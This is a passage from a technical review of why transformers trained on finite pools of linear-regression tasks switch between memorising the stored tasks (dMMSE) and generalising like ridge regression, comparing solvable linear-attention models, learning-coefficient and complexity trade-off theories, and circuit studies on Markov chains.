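If neither capacity nor training time fully explains the gap, the path that training takes may explain it. Raventós and colleagues compared small models trained on finite pools of weight vectors w with models that received a new w in every sequence. The models in each pair had the same initial parameters, inputs and noise, and differed only in their weight vectors. They averaged the parameters of each pair and measured the training loss of the resulting model. If both models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, the averaged model should also have a low loss.

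For pools of about 2¹³ vectors or more, the average of the two networks had only slightly higher loss than the networks themselves. For smaller pools, its loss was much higher. So training on a large finite pool seems to lead to nearly the same solution as training on unlimited tasks. Other solutions have a lower training loss, but gradient descent didn't reach them in these runs.

This description doesn't explain why gradient descent stops there. The researchers suggest some form of implicit regularisation, a preference that comes from the training process rather than from an explicit penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the preference as a trade-off between an estimator's loss and its complexity.

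### The number of tasks and their similarity

A count of training tasks ignores how different they are. A thousand nearly identical weight vectors tell a model less about linear functions in general than a thousand vectors pointing in all directions. Goddard and colleagues, whose models learned from a cap of the sphere and then worked on the rest of it, varied the number of vectors and the width of the cap together. They trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap angles from 15° to 180° and 10 pool sizes from 4 to 2,048. They counted a model as generalising if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. The models fell into three groups:

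| Stored vectors | Cap | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Any width | Poor | Poor |
| Many | Narrow | Good | Poor |
| Many | Wide | Good | Good |

An experiment that varies only M would not reveal the second group. These models solve new tasks inside the cap, so they no longer rely on individual stored vectors, but they still use the fact that all training vectors point in similar directions. This lets them beat least squares on such tasks when contexts are short. In effect, they have learned a prior that covers more than the training pool but less than the whole sphere.

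The cap width a model needs to do well on tasks on the opposite side of the sphere depends on how many vectors the cap contains, so the boundary for those tasks runs diagonally through the grid. Models trained on wide caps with few vectors did badly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the vectors were too far apart. In ten dimensions, a 30° cap covers about 0.03% of the sphere, so the same number of vectors fills it far more densely than a wide cap.

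With a large enough pool of training tasks, transformers beat dMMSE on tasks between stored vectors at every cap width. When Goddard and colleagues scaled errors to the size of the cap, transformers began to beat dMMSE at about the same pool size for all widths. So the number of training tasks mainly determines whether a model goes beyond its stored vectors, while their spread mainly determines how far it goes.

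The threshold in M rises with d and, in small models, with depth, whereas the critical cap angle depended on neither. The pool sizes are not comparable between the studies, because Goddard and colleagues trained on about 7 million sequences per model, compared with 128 million for the base model, and used a fixed error cutoff instead of the direction of further training. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though some of Goddard and colleagues' models covered the whole sphere after training on at most 2,048 vectors.

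### How noise might affect the threshold

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured how the threshold in M changes with the noise level at a fixed dimension, or to have trained a transformer on a finite pool of tasks with noise levels that vary between sequences. Raventós and colleagues changed the noise only together with d. Their appendix gives σ² as 0.5, 0.707, 0.866 and 1 for d = 8, 16, 24 and 32, but these must be standard deviations, because the variance at d = 8 is 0.25 everywhere else in the paper. Wurgaft and colleagues used a noise variance one-eighth as large at d = 8, but their sequence lengths and training schedule also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of noise.

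Two results partly address whether noise shifts the transition. In a solvable model with linear attention, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) finds the transition at M = d whatever the noise level. For softmax transformers, the only direct measurement comes from Goddard and colleagues, who found that the critical cap angle rose by 15° when they added label noise. They tested angles 15° apart, so this is the smallest shift they could have detected. The noise was also stronger relative to the signal than in the finite-pool experiments, because the weight vectors had length 1.

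It would be risky to conclude that noise also raises the threshold in M. Knowing the cap is most useful when the examples leave w uncertain. In ten dimensions, ten noiseless examples determine w exactly, and the cap then adds nothing. Noise leaves w uncertain, so the cap helps at every context length and a specialised solution has a more lasting advantage.

For a finite pool, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Noise makes it harder to tell which stored vector produced the context. By a rough calculation for d = 8 and M = 2¹⁵, four labels carry enough information to identify the vector at a noise variance of 0.01, and seven do at 0.25. At a variance of 4, even 15 labels carry only a little more than half the information needed. In sequences of 16 pairs, memorising the pool therefore reduces the training loss less when labels are noisier, which should lower the threshold.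 This argument ignores how noise affects the speed of learning, so only an experiment can show whether noise raises or lowers the threshold.

Mixing noise levels would add a complication that neither kind of experiment has alone. Suppose the pool is again w = 1 and w = −0.5, and the noise level is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. After 16 pairs of (1, 0.3), the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pool gives a probability of 0.72 to the higher noise level, even though the labels are identical, because neither stored vector fits them and only noise can explain the misfit under this prior. The estimate is then 0.75, compared with 0.99 when the noise level is known to be 0.5. With a Gaussian prior on w, the same labels make the lower noise level overwhelmingly more likely, and the estimate is 0.30.

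A transformer below the threshold might therefore treat labels from an unfamiliar task as noisy, while one above it would treat them as clean labels from a new function. Testing both on noiseless contexts from new tasks would show whether the noise estimate changes at the same pool size as the estimate of w.

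## Where the threshold lies in models that can be solved exactly

Raventós and colleagues found their threshold by experiment, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for the base model at d = 8. Lu, Letey and colleagues, in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculate a similar threshold for a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer. They derive the trained model's error on stored and on new tasks. With long contexts, the two errors become nearly equal once the pool holds about as many tasks as w has dimensions. At d = 8 that is about 8 tasks, some 2,000 times fewer than the softmax transformer needed.

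### A one-layer model that ridge regression can train

The model has a single attention head, which writes its prediction into the query's empty label slot. Lu and colleagues set to zero a few parameters that should contribute little, which leaves

ŷ = x∗·(Γh + γs),  where h = (d/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and s = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ²

For a given sequence, the prediction is a weighted sum of d(d + 1) numbers computed from the data: each query entry times each entry of h, and each query entry times s. Training sets only the weights, which are the entries of the d × d matrix Γ and the vector γ.

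These products act as fixed features, so training is an ordinary linear regression in which each of the n training sequences is one data point. Weight decay makes it a ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution, so Lu and colleagues can calculate the trained model's error without following the training steps. This ridge regression fits the model's parameters once, during training, and is separate from the ridge regression used as a reference for predictions within a context.

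The mean squared label s carries information about the noise, but in this formula it can only add a fixed direction to the estimate. The model cannot multiply h by s, as the later layers of a deeper linear transformer can, so it shrinks clean and noisy contexts by the same amount. When w and −w are equally likely, s is almost useless, so the intuition below leaves it out.

### Sizes that grow together

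Lu and colleagues' formulas are exact only in the limit of large d, with the context length N and the number of tasks M growing in proportion to d, and the number of sequences n in proportion to d². It takes about d examples in a context to determine w, about d task vectors in the pool to show how tasks vary in d dimensions, and about d² sequences to fit Γ, which has d² entries. At d = 100, this means hundreds of examples per context, hundreds of tasks and tens of thousands of sequences. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 agree with the results.

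The model trains on a fixed set of sequences until the fit is complete. This produces a second kind of double descent, in the number of training sequences instead of the number of examples in a context. Without weight decay, the error has a peak at n = d², where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label. For very long contexts and unlimited tasks, the error on a noisy label beyond that point is

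σ² · n/(n − d²)

With 2d² sequences, the error is therefore still twice the noise variance. Weight decay lowers the peak. Lu and colleagues also measured how many sequences several transformers, including softmax models with feed-forward blocks, could fit exactly. That number grew as a power of d, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13, so the d² scaling roughly holds beyond the solvable model.

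### What changes at one task per dimension

The main result concerns κ = M/d, the number of tasks per dimension. Lu and colleagues measure the task gap, the model's error on new tasks minus its error on stored ones. Ridge regression has a gap of zero because it ignores the pool. In the limit of very long contexts and very many sequences, the linear model's gap is

(1 − κ) · (1 + σ²/(1 + σ²) · Nd/n) for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1

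The paper prints the last ratio inverted, as n/(Nd). Its general error formula gives Nd/n, which also makes sense because more training sequences should reduce the error.

The factor 1 − κ comes from the rank of a matrix. In this setting, the inputs have variance 1/d per entry and the weights have variance 1, so a noiseless label has variance 1. The vector h is then a rough estimate of w. Its average over contexts from one task is w, and each entry has an error variance of about q = (1 + σ²)d/N. Let R = (1/M) Σ w⁽ⁱ⁾w⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ be the covariance of the stored tasks. With unlimited sequences, training finds

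Γ = R(R + qI)⁻¹

Along a direction in which the stored tasks have variance r, the model multiplies h by r/(r + q). As contexts grow, q approaches 0, so this factor approaches 1 in every direction that the stored vectors span and stays at 0 in the others. With M < d stored vectors, R has rank M, and the model discards a share 1 − M/d of a typical new w. Once M reaches d, the stored vectors span every direction.

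If d = 2 and the pool contains only w = (1, 0), then for a long context from the new task (0.3, 0.8), the linear model estimates (0.3, 0). It estimates the first entry from the context and has learned to set the second to zero. dMMSE would return (1, 0), the only vector in the pool. If the pool also contains (0, 1), the linear model recovers every w exactly, but dMMSE can still return only one of the two stored vectors or an average of them. So even below κ = 1, the linear model has learned a subspace rather than a list of tasks.

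The second factor in the formula describes how training on a limited number of sequences fits some of the noise in h. This happens in the directions that the pool doesn't cover, where h contains only noise. So with fewer than d tasks and a fixed number of sequences, longer contexts can make predictions on new tasks worse.

The change is sharp only for very long contexts. The table shows the task gap that the paper's formulas give for unlimited sequences and a noise variance of 3% of the signal variance, as in the softmax experiments at d = 8.

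| κ | Tasks at d = 8 | N = 2d | N = 20d | Very long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.021 | 0.0008 | 0 |

At N = 2d, the context length in the softmax experiments, the gap shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change at κ = 1. For large task pools, the gap falls as 1/κ, so doubling the number of tasks halves it.

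dMMSE's gap depends on the distance to the nearest stored vector and shrinks far more slowly than the linear model's as the number of stored tasks M grows. For very large M, it shrinks only as M^(−2/(d−1)), so halving it takes about 11 times as many tasks at d = 8 and nearly 10¹⁵ times as many at d = 100. For d = 100 and 200 stored tasks, a rough calculation puts the gap above 1.3, so dMMSE does worse on new tasks than always predicting zero. The linear model's gap is close to zero with the same 200 tasks.

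### When tasks favour some directions

If the rank of R explains the transition, the transition should move when tasks do not vary in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* by solving the same model for tasks drawn from N(0, C_train), with any covariance matrix C_train. The transition then lies at κ = rank(C_train)/d, whatever the test tasks are.

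In one of their examples, d = 80 and the training tasks vary in only half of the dimensions, so the transition comes at κ = 0.5, or 40 tasks. On test tasks that vary in all 80 dimensions, the formula gives an error of about half the signal variance however large the pool becomes, because the training tasks never vary in the other 40. The transition therefore shows when the model has learned all it can from this kind of task, but how useful that is depends on how well the training and test tasks align.

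A direction in which tasks vary by only a millionth adds as much to the rank as one in which they vary strongly. In the model, however, a direction has little effect when r is much smaller than q, because the factor r/(r + q) stays near zero. Letey and colleagues' simulations of the transition used 6,400 examples per context to make q small. In contexts of ordinary length, where q is larger, weak directions would hardly affect the error on tasks like those in training, and the gap could become small well before M reaches the rank.

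Training on more tasks can even increase the error when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Letey and colleagues found this for some tests that concentrate on directions in which the training tasks vary little. A likely reason is that a model trained on more tasks learns more reliably to ignore those directions. With few tasks, training on a more concentrated distribution than the test distribution can also help, since the model then learns a few important directions well.

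They also tested whether the theory applies to nonlinear models, using a two-layer softmax transformer with d = 20. Their formula contains a term for the mismatch between training and test tasks. Across many test distributions, this term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's actual error, compared with 0.39 for a standard measure of matrix similarity. This supports the theory's account of which test tasks are hard, but the experiment didn't test where the softmax transformer's threshold lies.

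### Counting tasks and counting sequences

Other exact results seem to give a different threshold. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) studies nearly the same model, without the s term, trained by stochastic gradient descent. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, its bound on the excess error over the best such model after T tasks is about d²/T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound therefore guarantees a small excess error only when T is larger than about d², whereas Lu and colleagues find a transition at d.

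The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues use each task for a single sequence, so their T is both the number of tasks and the number of sequences. In either analysis, fitting the d² entries of Γ requires about d² sequences. Lu and colleagues vary the two numbers separately and find that the sequences can share far fewer tasks. With M = d tasks and n = d² sequences, for example, each task supplies d sequences.

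Wu and colleagues' claim that the required number of tasks is independent of dimension holds only when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. Their bound replaces d² with an effective dimension that counts the entries of Γ that matter. If the input variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound is about (N² + log²T)/T, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on d.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) likewise gives every sequence its own task. It solves the training dynamics of a one-layer linear model exactly for finite sizes and noiseless labels. With d = 10 and contexts of 100 examples, training on 10 sequences brought the training error close to zero while the test error rose, but with 100 sequences the test error fell throughout training.

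Bai and Huang call these outcomes a memorization phase and a generalization phase, and place the boundary where the test error exceeds the training error by a factor of about six. They acknowledge that this is a rough cut-off, not a true phase transition. In a version without weight decay, the change came at somewhat more than d² sequences. Although they call the number of sequences "task diversity", their boundary belongs with the peak at n = d², not with κ = 1. A model with more parameters than training sequences can fit every label whether or not any task recurs, so here it memorises individual sequences.

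### Eight tasks or sixteen thousand

One of several reasons for the gap between 8 tasks and more than 16,000 is that the linear model cannot store a task list. At d = 8 it has 72 parameters, while a pool of 2¹⁴ vectors contains 131,072 numbers. In the long-context solution, the pool affects Γ only through R, which has 36 distinct entries, so two pools with the same R produce the same model. The softmax transformer can come close to dMMSE on small pools, but the linear model cannot implement dMMSE at any pool size, because the dMMSE weights depend exponentially on the squared errors of the stored vectors.

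The two studies also define the transition differently. Raventós and colleagues define it by the direction in which further training moves the transformer, which assumes that training could move it in either direction. With weight decay, the linear model's loss has a single minimum, so further training always leads there, and the transition at κ = 1 concerns how the model at that minimum performs on new tasks.

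The softmax transformer's performance starts to change much earlier, at about 64 tasks, so part of the discrepancy comes from how the threshold is defined. But 64 tasks is still κ = 8, and at N = 2d the linear model's gap has nearly disappeared by that value.

A model can also have a small gap without predicting like ridge regression, since one that always predicts zero has a gap of zero. With N = 2d, 3% noise and unlimited tasks, the one-layer linear model has an error of 0.34 on the noiseless label, against 0.03 for ridge regression, because a single attention layer with a fixed Γ cannot correct for the particular inputs in each context. Wu and colleagues prove that the same kind of model comes within a constant factor of ridge regression when training and test contexts have similar lengths. Their proof assumes that the signal variance is at most comparable to the noise variance, but in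 the softmax experiments the signal variance was 32 times the noise variance. Past the threshold in those experiments, models predict nearly optimally on new tasks, which this linear model does not do at any κ.

Lu and colleagues report a transition near κ = 1 in a softmax transformer with two attention layers and feed-forward blocks. Its gap approached zero somewhat below κ = 1, and the curves for d = 20, 40 and 80 nearly coincided. Lu and colleagues suggest that a more powerful architecture needs fewer tasks, but the larger softmax experiments would imply the opposite.

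Model size and the amount of training data may explain the conflict. By a rough count, this transformer has 4,500 parameters at d = 20, and it trained repeatedly on the same 4,000 sequences (10d²). At κ = 1 that is 200 sequences per task, compared with about 7,800 new sequences per task in the base model's runs at 2¹⁴ tasks. A small model with little data per task may never get close to dMMSE, in which case its gap would close early. Training the same transformer on many more sequences would test this.

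Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, solve a case where a larger model does need more tasks. The labels are a nonlinear function of w·x, plus noise. They compare two one-layer models using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and check the results in simulations. The feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned function. The kernel learner expands each input into a fixed set of nonlinear features and applies linear attention to those. At d = 32, the kernel learner has 559 features, so its attention matrix has about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner.

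With 24 tasks, contexts of 1,024 examples and 1.2 million training sequences, the simulated errors were:

| Model | Stored tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The kernel learner is slightly better on stored tasks and much worse on new ones. The rank argument explains why, since 24 tasks can span three quarters of a 32-dimensional space but only 4% of a 559-dimensional one. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the relevant ratio for the kernel learner is therefore tasks to features, so covering its feature space would take about 559 tasks.

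Measurements at different dimensions are evidence against explaining the softmax transformer's threshold in the same way, by a very large feature space. From d = 8 to d = 32, the 12-layer softmax transformer's threshold stayed at roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension, so it rose about fourfold. The number of quadratic features grows as d², so a threshold set by them would have risen about sixteenfold, and one set by higher-order features even more. The solvable models therefore predict the right growth with dimension, but the factor of 2,000 remains unexplained.

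## Why training favours the general estimator or the stored tasks

Unlike the one-layer linear model, a softmax transformer can closely approximate either dMMSE or ridge regression. Although dMMSE always has the lower training loss, many models approach ridge regression first, and some stay close to it. Two theories attribute this to a trade-off between an estimator's fit to the training data and its complexity. They measure complexity differently, and only one gives a formula for the model's predictions.

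### The ridge-like phase

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained 24 transformers that differed only in the number of stored weight vectors. Each pool of vectors contained all the smaller pools, and one model was trained with a new vector for every sequence. The problems had d = 8 and a noise variance of 0.125, with 16 pairs per sequence. Each model had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences.

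| Stored vectors | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Estimator at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 40 or earlier | dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | 1,360 and 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | 2,570 to 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | 24,900 and 29,700 | between the two |
| 362 to 724 | 28,300 to 39,900 | ridge regression |
| 1,024 or more | 138,000 to 150,000 | ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 vectors, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 182 and 256 vectors, it rose only part of the way, and the training loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended. The models with 362 to 724 vectors count as ridge-like, but their error on new tasks was lowest less than a third of the way through training, so it must have been slightly higher afterwards. This increase could be noise or the very slow start of the same shift towards dMMSE.

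Carroll and colleagues also recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences from stored tasks at about 2,200 points in training, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction separated dMMSE from ridge regression, although the analysis included neither estimator's predictions. The larger a model's task pool, the further its path bent towards ridge regression on its way to dMMSE. Principal component analysis can show bends even in random data, so the researchers trust these only because the error on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

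The change to ridge regression came at about 300 vectors, compared with more than 16,000 for Raventós and colleagues' base model. That model has eight layers instead of two but fewer parameters, and it saw slightly fewer training sequences. The noise level and learning rate also differed, and the two studies define the threshold differently, one by where training ends and the other by the direction of further training. Still, a gap this large suggests that the threshold depends heavily on the network and how it is trained.

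### The local learning coefficient

The first theory comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which *stagewise development in neural networks* describes as the broadness of a basin in the loss. Near a solution, if the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^c as ε goes to zero, the coefficient is c.

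For a single parameter w with loss w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so c = 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, c = 1/4, and a parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The coefficient c is therefore half of an effective number of parameters. It is high for a solution that needs many precisely set parameters, so a broad basin has a low coefficient.

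To see how c enters a choice between solutions, consider a Bayesian learner that has seen n training sequences and gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to exp(−n × loss), where the loss is the average negative log-likelihood. Near a solution with loss L, most of the weight comes from settings within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is about n^(−c). The total weight of the region is then about exp(−nL) · n^(−c). The learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of

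nL + c log n

Suppose the general solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the specialised one and a coefficient on log n that is 20 lower. At n = 1,000 sequences, the higher loss counts 10 against the general solution and the lower coefficient counts 138 for it, so it is favoured. At n = 100,000 the figures are 1,000 and 230, so the specialised solution is favoured. The switch happens at about 20,000 sequences, or about 43,000 if the loss gap is half as large. Because n grows faster than log n, the solution with the lower loss is always favoured once n is large enough.

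This accounts for all three ranges of pool size. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so the transformer should learn it without delay. With more tasks, dMMSE is still more accurate but also more complex, so the transformer learns ridge regression first and switches to dMMSE later. With a great many tasks, dMMSE's loss is only slightly lower and its complexity is high, so the switch should come too late to observe.

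### What the measured coefficients support

The coefficient depends on the network, so nobody can calculate it for dMMSE or ridge regression without specifying a network that implements them. Carroll and colleagues estimated it for their models at the end of training. They perturbed the parameters with random noise while gradients moved them back towards low loss, then multiplied the average rise in loss by a constant. For a loss that is quadratic in k parameters, this method gives the correct value, k/2.

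Among the models that ended near dMMSE, the coefficient rose with the size of the pool. It was below the ridge-like models' coefficient for small pools and rose above it at about the pool sizes where the ridge-like phase first appears, as the theory requires.

The agreement is weaker above 32 vectors, where the coefficient stopped rising. By a rough calculation, the loss gap between the two estimators shrinks by only 10 to 15% between 32 and 128 vectors. The formula therefore predicts that the error on new tasks will stop falling at almost the same time for both pool sizes, but it reached its minimum 4.6 times later with 128 vectors. The researchers suspect that these models approximate dMMSE incompletely. Their own estimates are also least reliable for models trained on small pools, where the sampling had not settled by the end.

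The account of large pools is untested because no model reaches dMMSE there. The loss gap shrinks only slowly as M grows. Sixteen labels at this noise level carry about 26 bits of information about w, so dMMSE keeps a clear advantage until the pool approaches 2²⁶ vectors. With a pool of a few hundred vectors, the loss gap is still large, so complexity would have to account for most of the delay.

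The formula also predicts that every model capable of dMMSE will eventually turn to it, so it does not explain a lasting threshold. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of plasticity (the network becoming harder to change) as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. Some evidence supports the last. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks the coefficient during training and finds that its changes coincide with changes in a model's behaviour and internal structure. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the coefficient fell late in training for every pool size, and in a similar regression transformer such a fall coincided with many internal weights collapsing to zero. Models near the threshold would have been due to turn to dMMSE at about that time.

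### A weighted mix of two estimators

Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's output directly, as a blend:

ŷ = p · ŷ_dMMSE + (1 − p) · ŷ_ridge

The share p acts as the probability that dMMSE is the better strategy, given the training so far. It depends on the number of training steps t and, through the other terms, on the pool:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)),  η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − (B_dMMSE^β − B_ridge^β) log 2

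ΔL is the amount by which ridge regression's average training loss exceeds that of dMMSE. B is an estimator's complexity in bits. To measure it, the researchers wrote each estimator as a short Python program, added any numbers it has to store, compressed the result with four methods, and took the size of the smallest file. The file for dMMSE contains all M tasks in the pool, so it grows with M.

The first term of η is the evidence from training. An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to t, but a network's loss typically falls as a power of training time, so the exponent 1 − α slows the growth. The second term favours simpler estimators. With β = 1, each extra bit would halve an estimator's prior probability, and a smaller β reduces this penalty. The free parameters are α, β and γ.

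Suppose 1 − α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.05 and the complexity term is 10. Then p is 0.7% after 10,000 steps, 50% after 40,000 and 99.3% after 90,000. If a larger pool doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL, p reaches 50% after 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. A run of 100,000 steps would then end close to ridge regression, and the model would appear to have crossed a threshold.

In the regression experiments, d was 8, 12 or 16, the contexts had 16, 32 or 64 pairs, and the noise variance was d/256. For each configuration, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 models on pools of 4 to 4,096 vectors for 100,000 steps. They fitted the three parameters to the models' predictions at 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time, and kept the rest for testing. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. The values of p also correlated at 0.99 with a direct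 measure of where each model lay between the two estimators.

The R² of 0.97 is limited evidence for the formula, because the two estimators make similar predictions on most long contexts. By a rough calculation for d = 8 and 64 stored vectors, a formula that always picked the wrong estimator would score about 0.8 with 16 pairs and 0.95 with 64 pairs. The correlation of 0.99 is better evidence, since it concerns the balance between the estimators, which the researchers did not use to fit the formula. They left out the earliest part of training, when neither estimator describes the model, and they tested the formula only on stored tasks, so whether the same p describes predictions on new tasks is unknown.

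### What the formula predicts and what it fits

Before any parameters are fitted, the theory predicts that the simpler estimator comes first, that the one with the lower loss replaces it, and that the change follows an S-shaped curve in t^(1−α). It does not predict when the change happens or how strongly complexity counts, because those depend on the fitted parameters. The exponents α and β both have large effects. Setting β to 1 penalised complexity far too heavily, and removing α made memorisation much too fast. The fitted β also fell as the feed-forward layers became wider, which suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less, but the theory does not predict this.

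Wurgaft and colleagues present one further result as a prediction, that the time to the midpoint grows faster than the pool. Setting η to zero gives

t* = [(B_dMMSE^β − B_ridge^β) log 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

For large pools, B_dMMSE is roughly proportional to M, so t* grows roughly as M^(β/(1−α)), and somewhat faster because ΔL shrinks as M grows. The form of the theory does not guarantee that t* grows faster than linearly in M, since that depends largely on the fitted α and β.

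They also tested the prediction on a different problem, in which the model sees balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the type of the next ball. As predicted, the delay grew faster than the number of urns. But with 256 and 512 urns, in runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, memorisation was slower than the formula predicted.

For regression, the evidence is ambiguous. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, error on new tasks took only 11.6 times as many steps to reach its minimum when the pool had 256 vectors instead of 16, a 16-fold increase. But these minima all came within the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising steadily from zero. Measured by the sum of the learning rates, the delay was about 130-fold. Raventós and colleagues' exponent of 0.47 also implies that the number of steps grows more slowly than linearly. However, both measurements are of the start of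 the turn, while the formula is about its midpoint.

The formula predicts that p should approach 1 wherever dMMSE has the lower loss, but at a constant learning rate p levelled off well below 1 in many models. Lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the predicted curve. In regression, this worked when the learning rate warmed up over 500 steps but not when it warmed up over 5,000. The formula does not account for these details of optimisation.

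### What "Bayesian" means in this dispute

Raventós and colleagues call models above the threshold non-Bayesian, while Wurgaft and colleagues call in-context learning approximately Bayesian. They mean different things by "Bayesian" because they apply Bayes' rule to different unknowns.

| Unknown | Prior | Evidence | Optimal result | Do models above the threshold match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | Equal weight on each stored vector | The context | dMMSE | No |
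| Weight vector | Gaussian | The context | Ridge regression | Closely |
| Choice of estimator | Simpler is more probable | The training data | A blend with share p | Closely, with fitted parameters |
| Network parameters | Spread over all settings | The training data | Lowest nL + c log n | Apparently not |

The first row gives the usual sense. Zhao, for example, calls in-context learning amortized Bayesian inference because the model learns once, during training, to approximate the posterior prediction for its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that this approximation fails for large task pools. Wurgaft and colleagues do not dispute that finding, and their own claim is compatible with it. They claim that settling on ridge regression can be the rational outcome for a learner that prefers simple estimators and uses its evidence inefficiently.

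Based on the last row, Carroll and colleagues suggest a third description, "non-Bayesian pre-training". If training followed the posterior over network parameters, models above the threshold would eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but the models in their runs did not.

If the prior can be chosen freely, almost any outcome is optimal for some Bayesian learner, so the claim about estimators has content only because Wurgaft and colleagues commit to specific formulas for evidence and complexity. Comparison with an unconstrained learner shows how much these formulas matter. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen consider a learner that starts without knowing the training tasks and infers them from the data as well as possible. Its excess loss is about half the number of unknown quantities divided by the number of training observations. They derive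 this for documents made from topics, but the same rule holds generally for well-behaved statistical models.

At M = 2¹⁵, Raventós and colleagues' base model was trained on about 7,800 labels for every number in the task pool. An ideal learner, given that the tasks repeated, would have learned the pool long before training ended. The transformer used its training data far less efficiently, and α and β account for the difference.

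The blend also differs from the Bayesian mixtures of task families described earlier because its weight p depends only on training, whereas their weights change with each example. A complete Bayesian treatment would also update p from the context, and a few labels from an unfamiliar task would usually be enough to rule out a small pool of stored tasks. Such a predictor would use dMMSE on stored tasks and ridge regression on new ones, and would never lose its accuracy on new tasks. Carroll and colleagues' models with 16 to 128 vectors did lose it, so they cannot have been fully updating p from the context.

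### Separate circuits and partial memorisation

Neither theory explains how a network holds two strategies at once. Gibson and colleagues examined this directly, but they used Markov chains, so their results may not carry over to regression. Each of their sequences comes from one of K chains with ten states, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state. They traced the circuit behind each strategy by disabling connections one at a time.

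The model generalises by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging over the states that followed them. It memorises by averaging information about neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector that identifies the chain. A feed-forward layer then combines this vector with the current state to produce stored transition probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the other chain.

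With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised without ever building this general circuit. Near 94, some runs built it early and others never did, though they differed only in their random seed. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network computes, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. The effect of slowing the general circuit is hard to explain by a trade-off between loss and complexity alone, because the loss and complexity of the two solutions stayed the same and only the speed of learning changed.

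The upper limit, above which models would never memorise, was about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited ability to convert the identifying vector into the right transition probabilities. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that performs this conversion lowered the limit tenfold. A capacity limit like this would produce a lasting threshold, and neither trade-off formula includes one.

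The model also memorised only some of the chains. The share it memorised fell steadily as the number of chains rose beyond about 256, and by extrapolation would reach zero near 5,000. An intermediate regression model might likewise have memorised only some of the stored vectors, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' formula applies the same blend to all of them.

The measurements by Wurgaft and colleagues would not easily distinguish a blend of the two estimators from partial memorisation. Let G² again be the average squared gap between dMMSE and ridge regression. A model that blends them equally on every context has an average squared distance of G²/4 from each. A model that uses dMMSE for half the stored vectors and ridge regression for the rest has an average squared distance of G²/2 from each. Both models are equally far from the two estimators, so the relative measure that Wurgaft and colleagues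 report is 0.5 in either case. For the same pool of 64 vectors as before, the blend would still reach an R² of about 0.95 with 16 pairs and 0.99 with 64 pairs even if the model had partially memorised the vectors. Measuring the error separately for each stored vector would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Where the theories could be told apart

The two trade-off theories predict the same order of events. Models trained on small task pools learn dMMSE directly, while those trained on intermediate pools first behave like ridge regression and take longer to switch to dMMSE as the pool grows. Both theories also imply that a model able to represent dMMSE will eventually adopt it if doing so lowers the loss. Reproducing the ridge-like phase is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.

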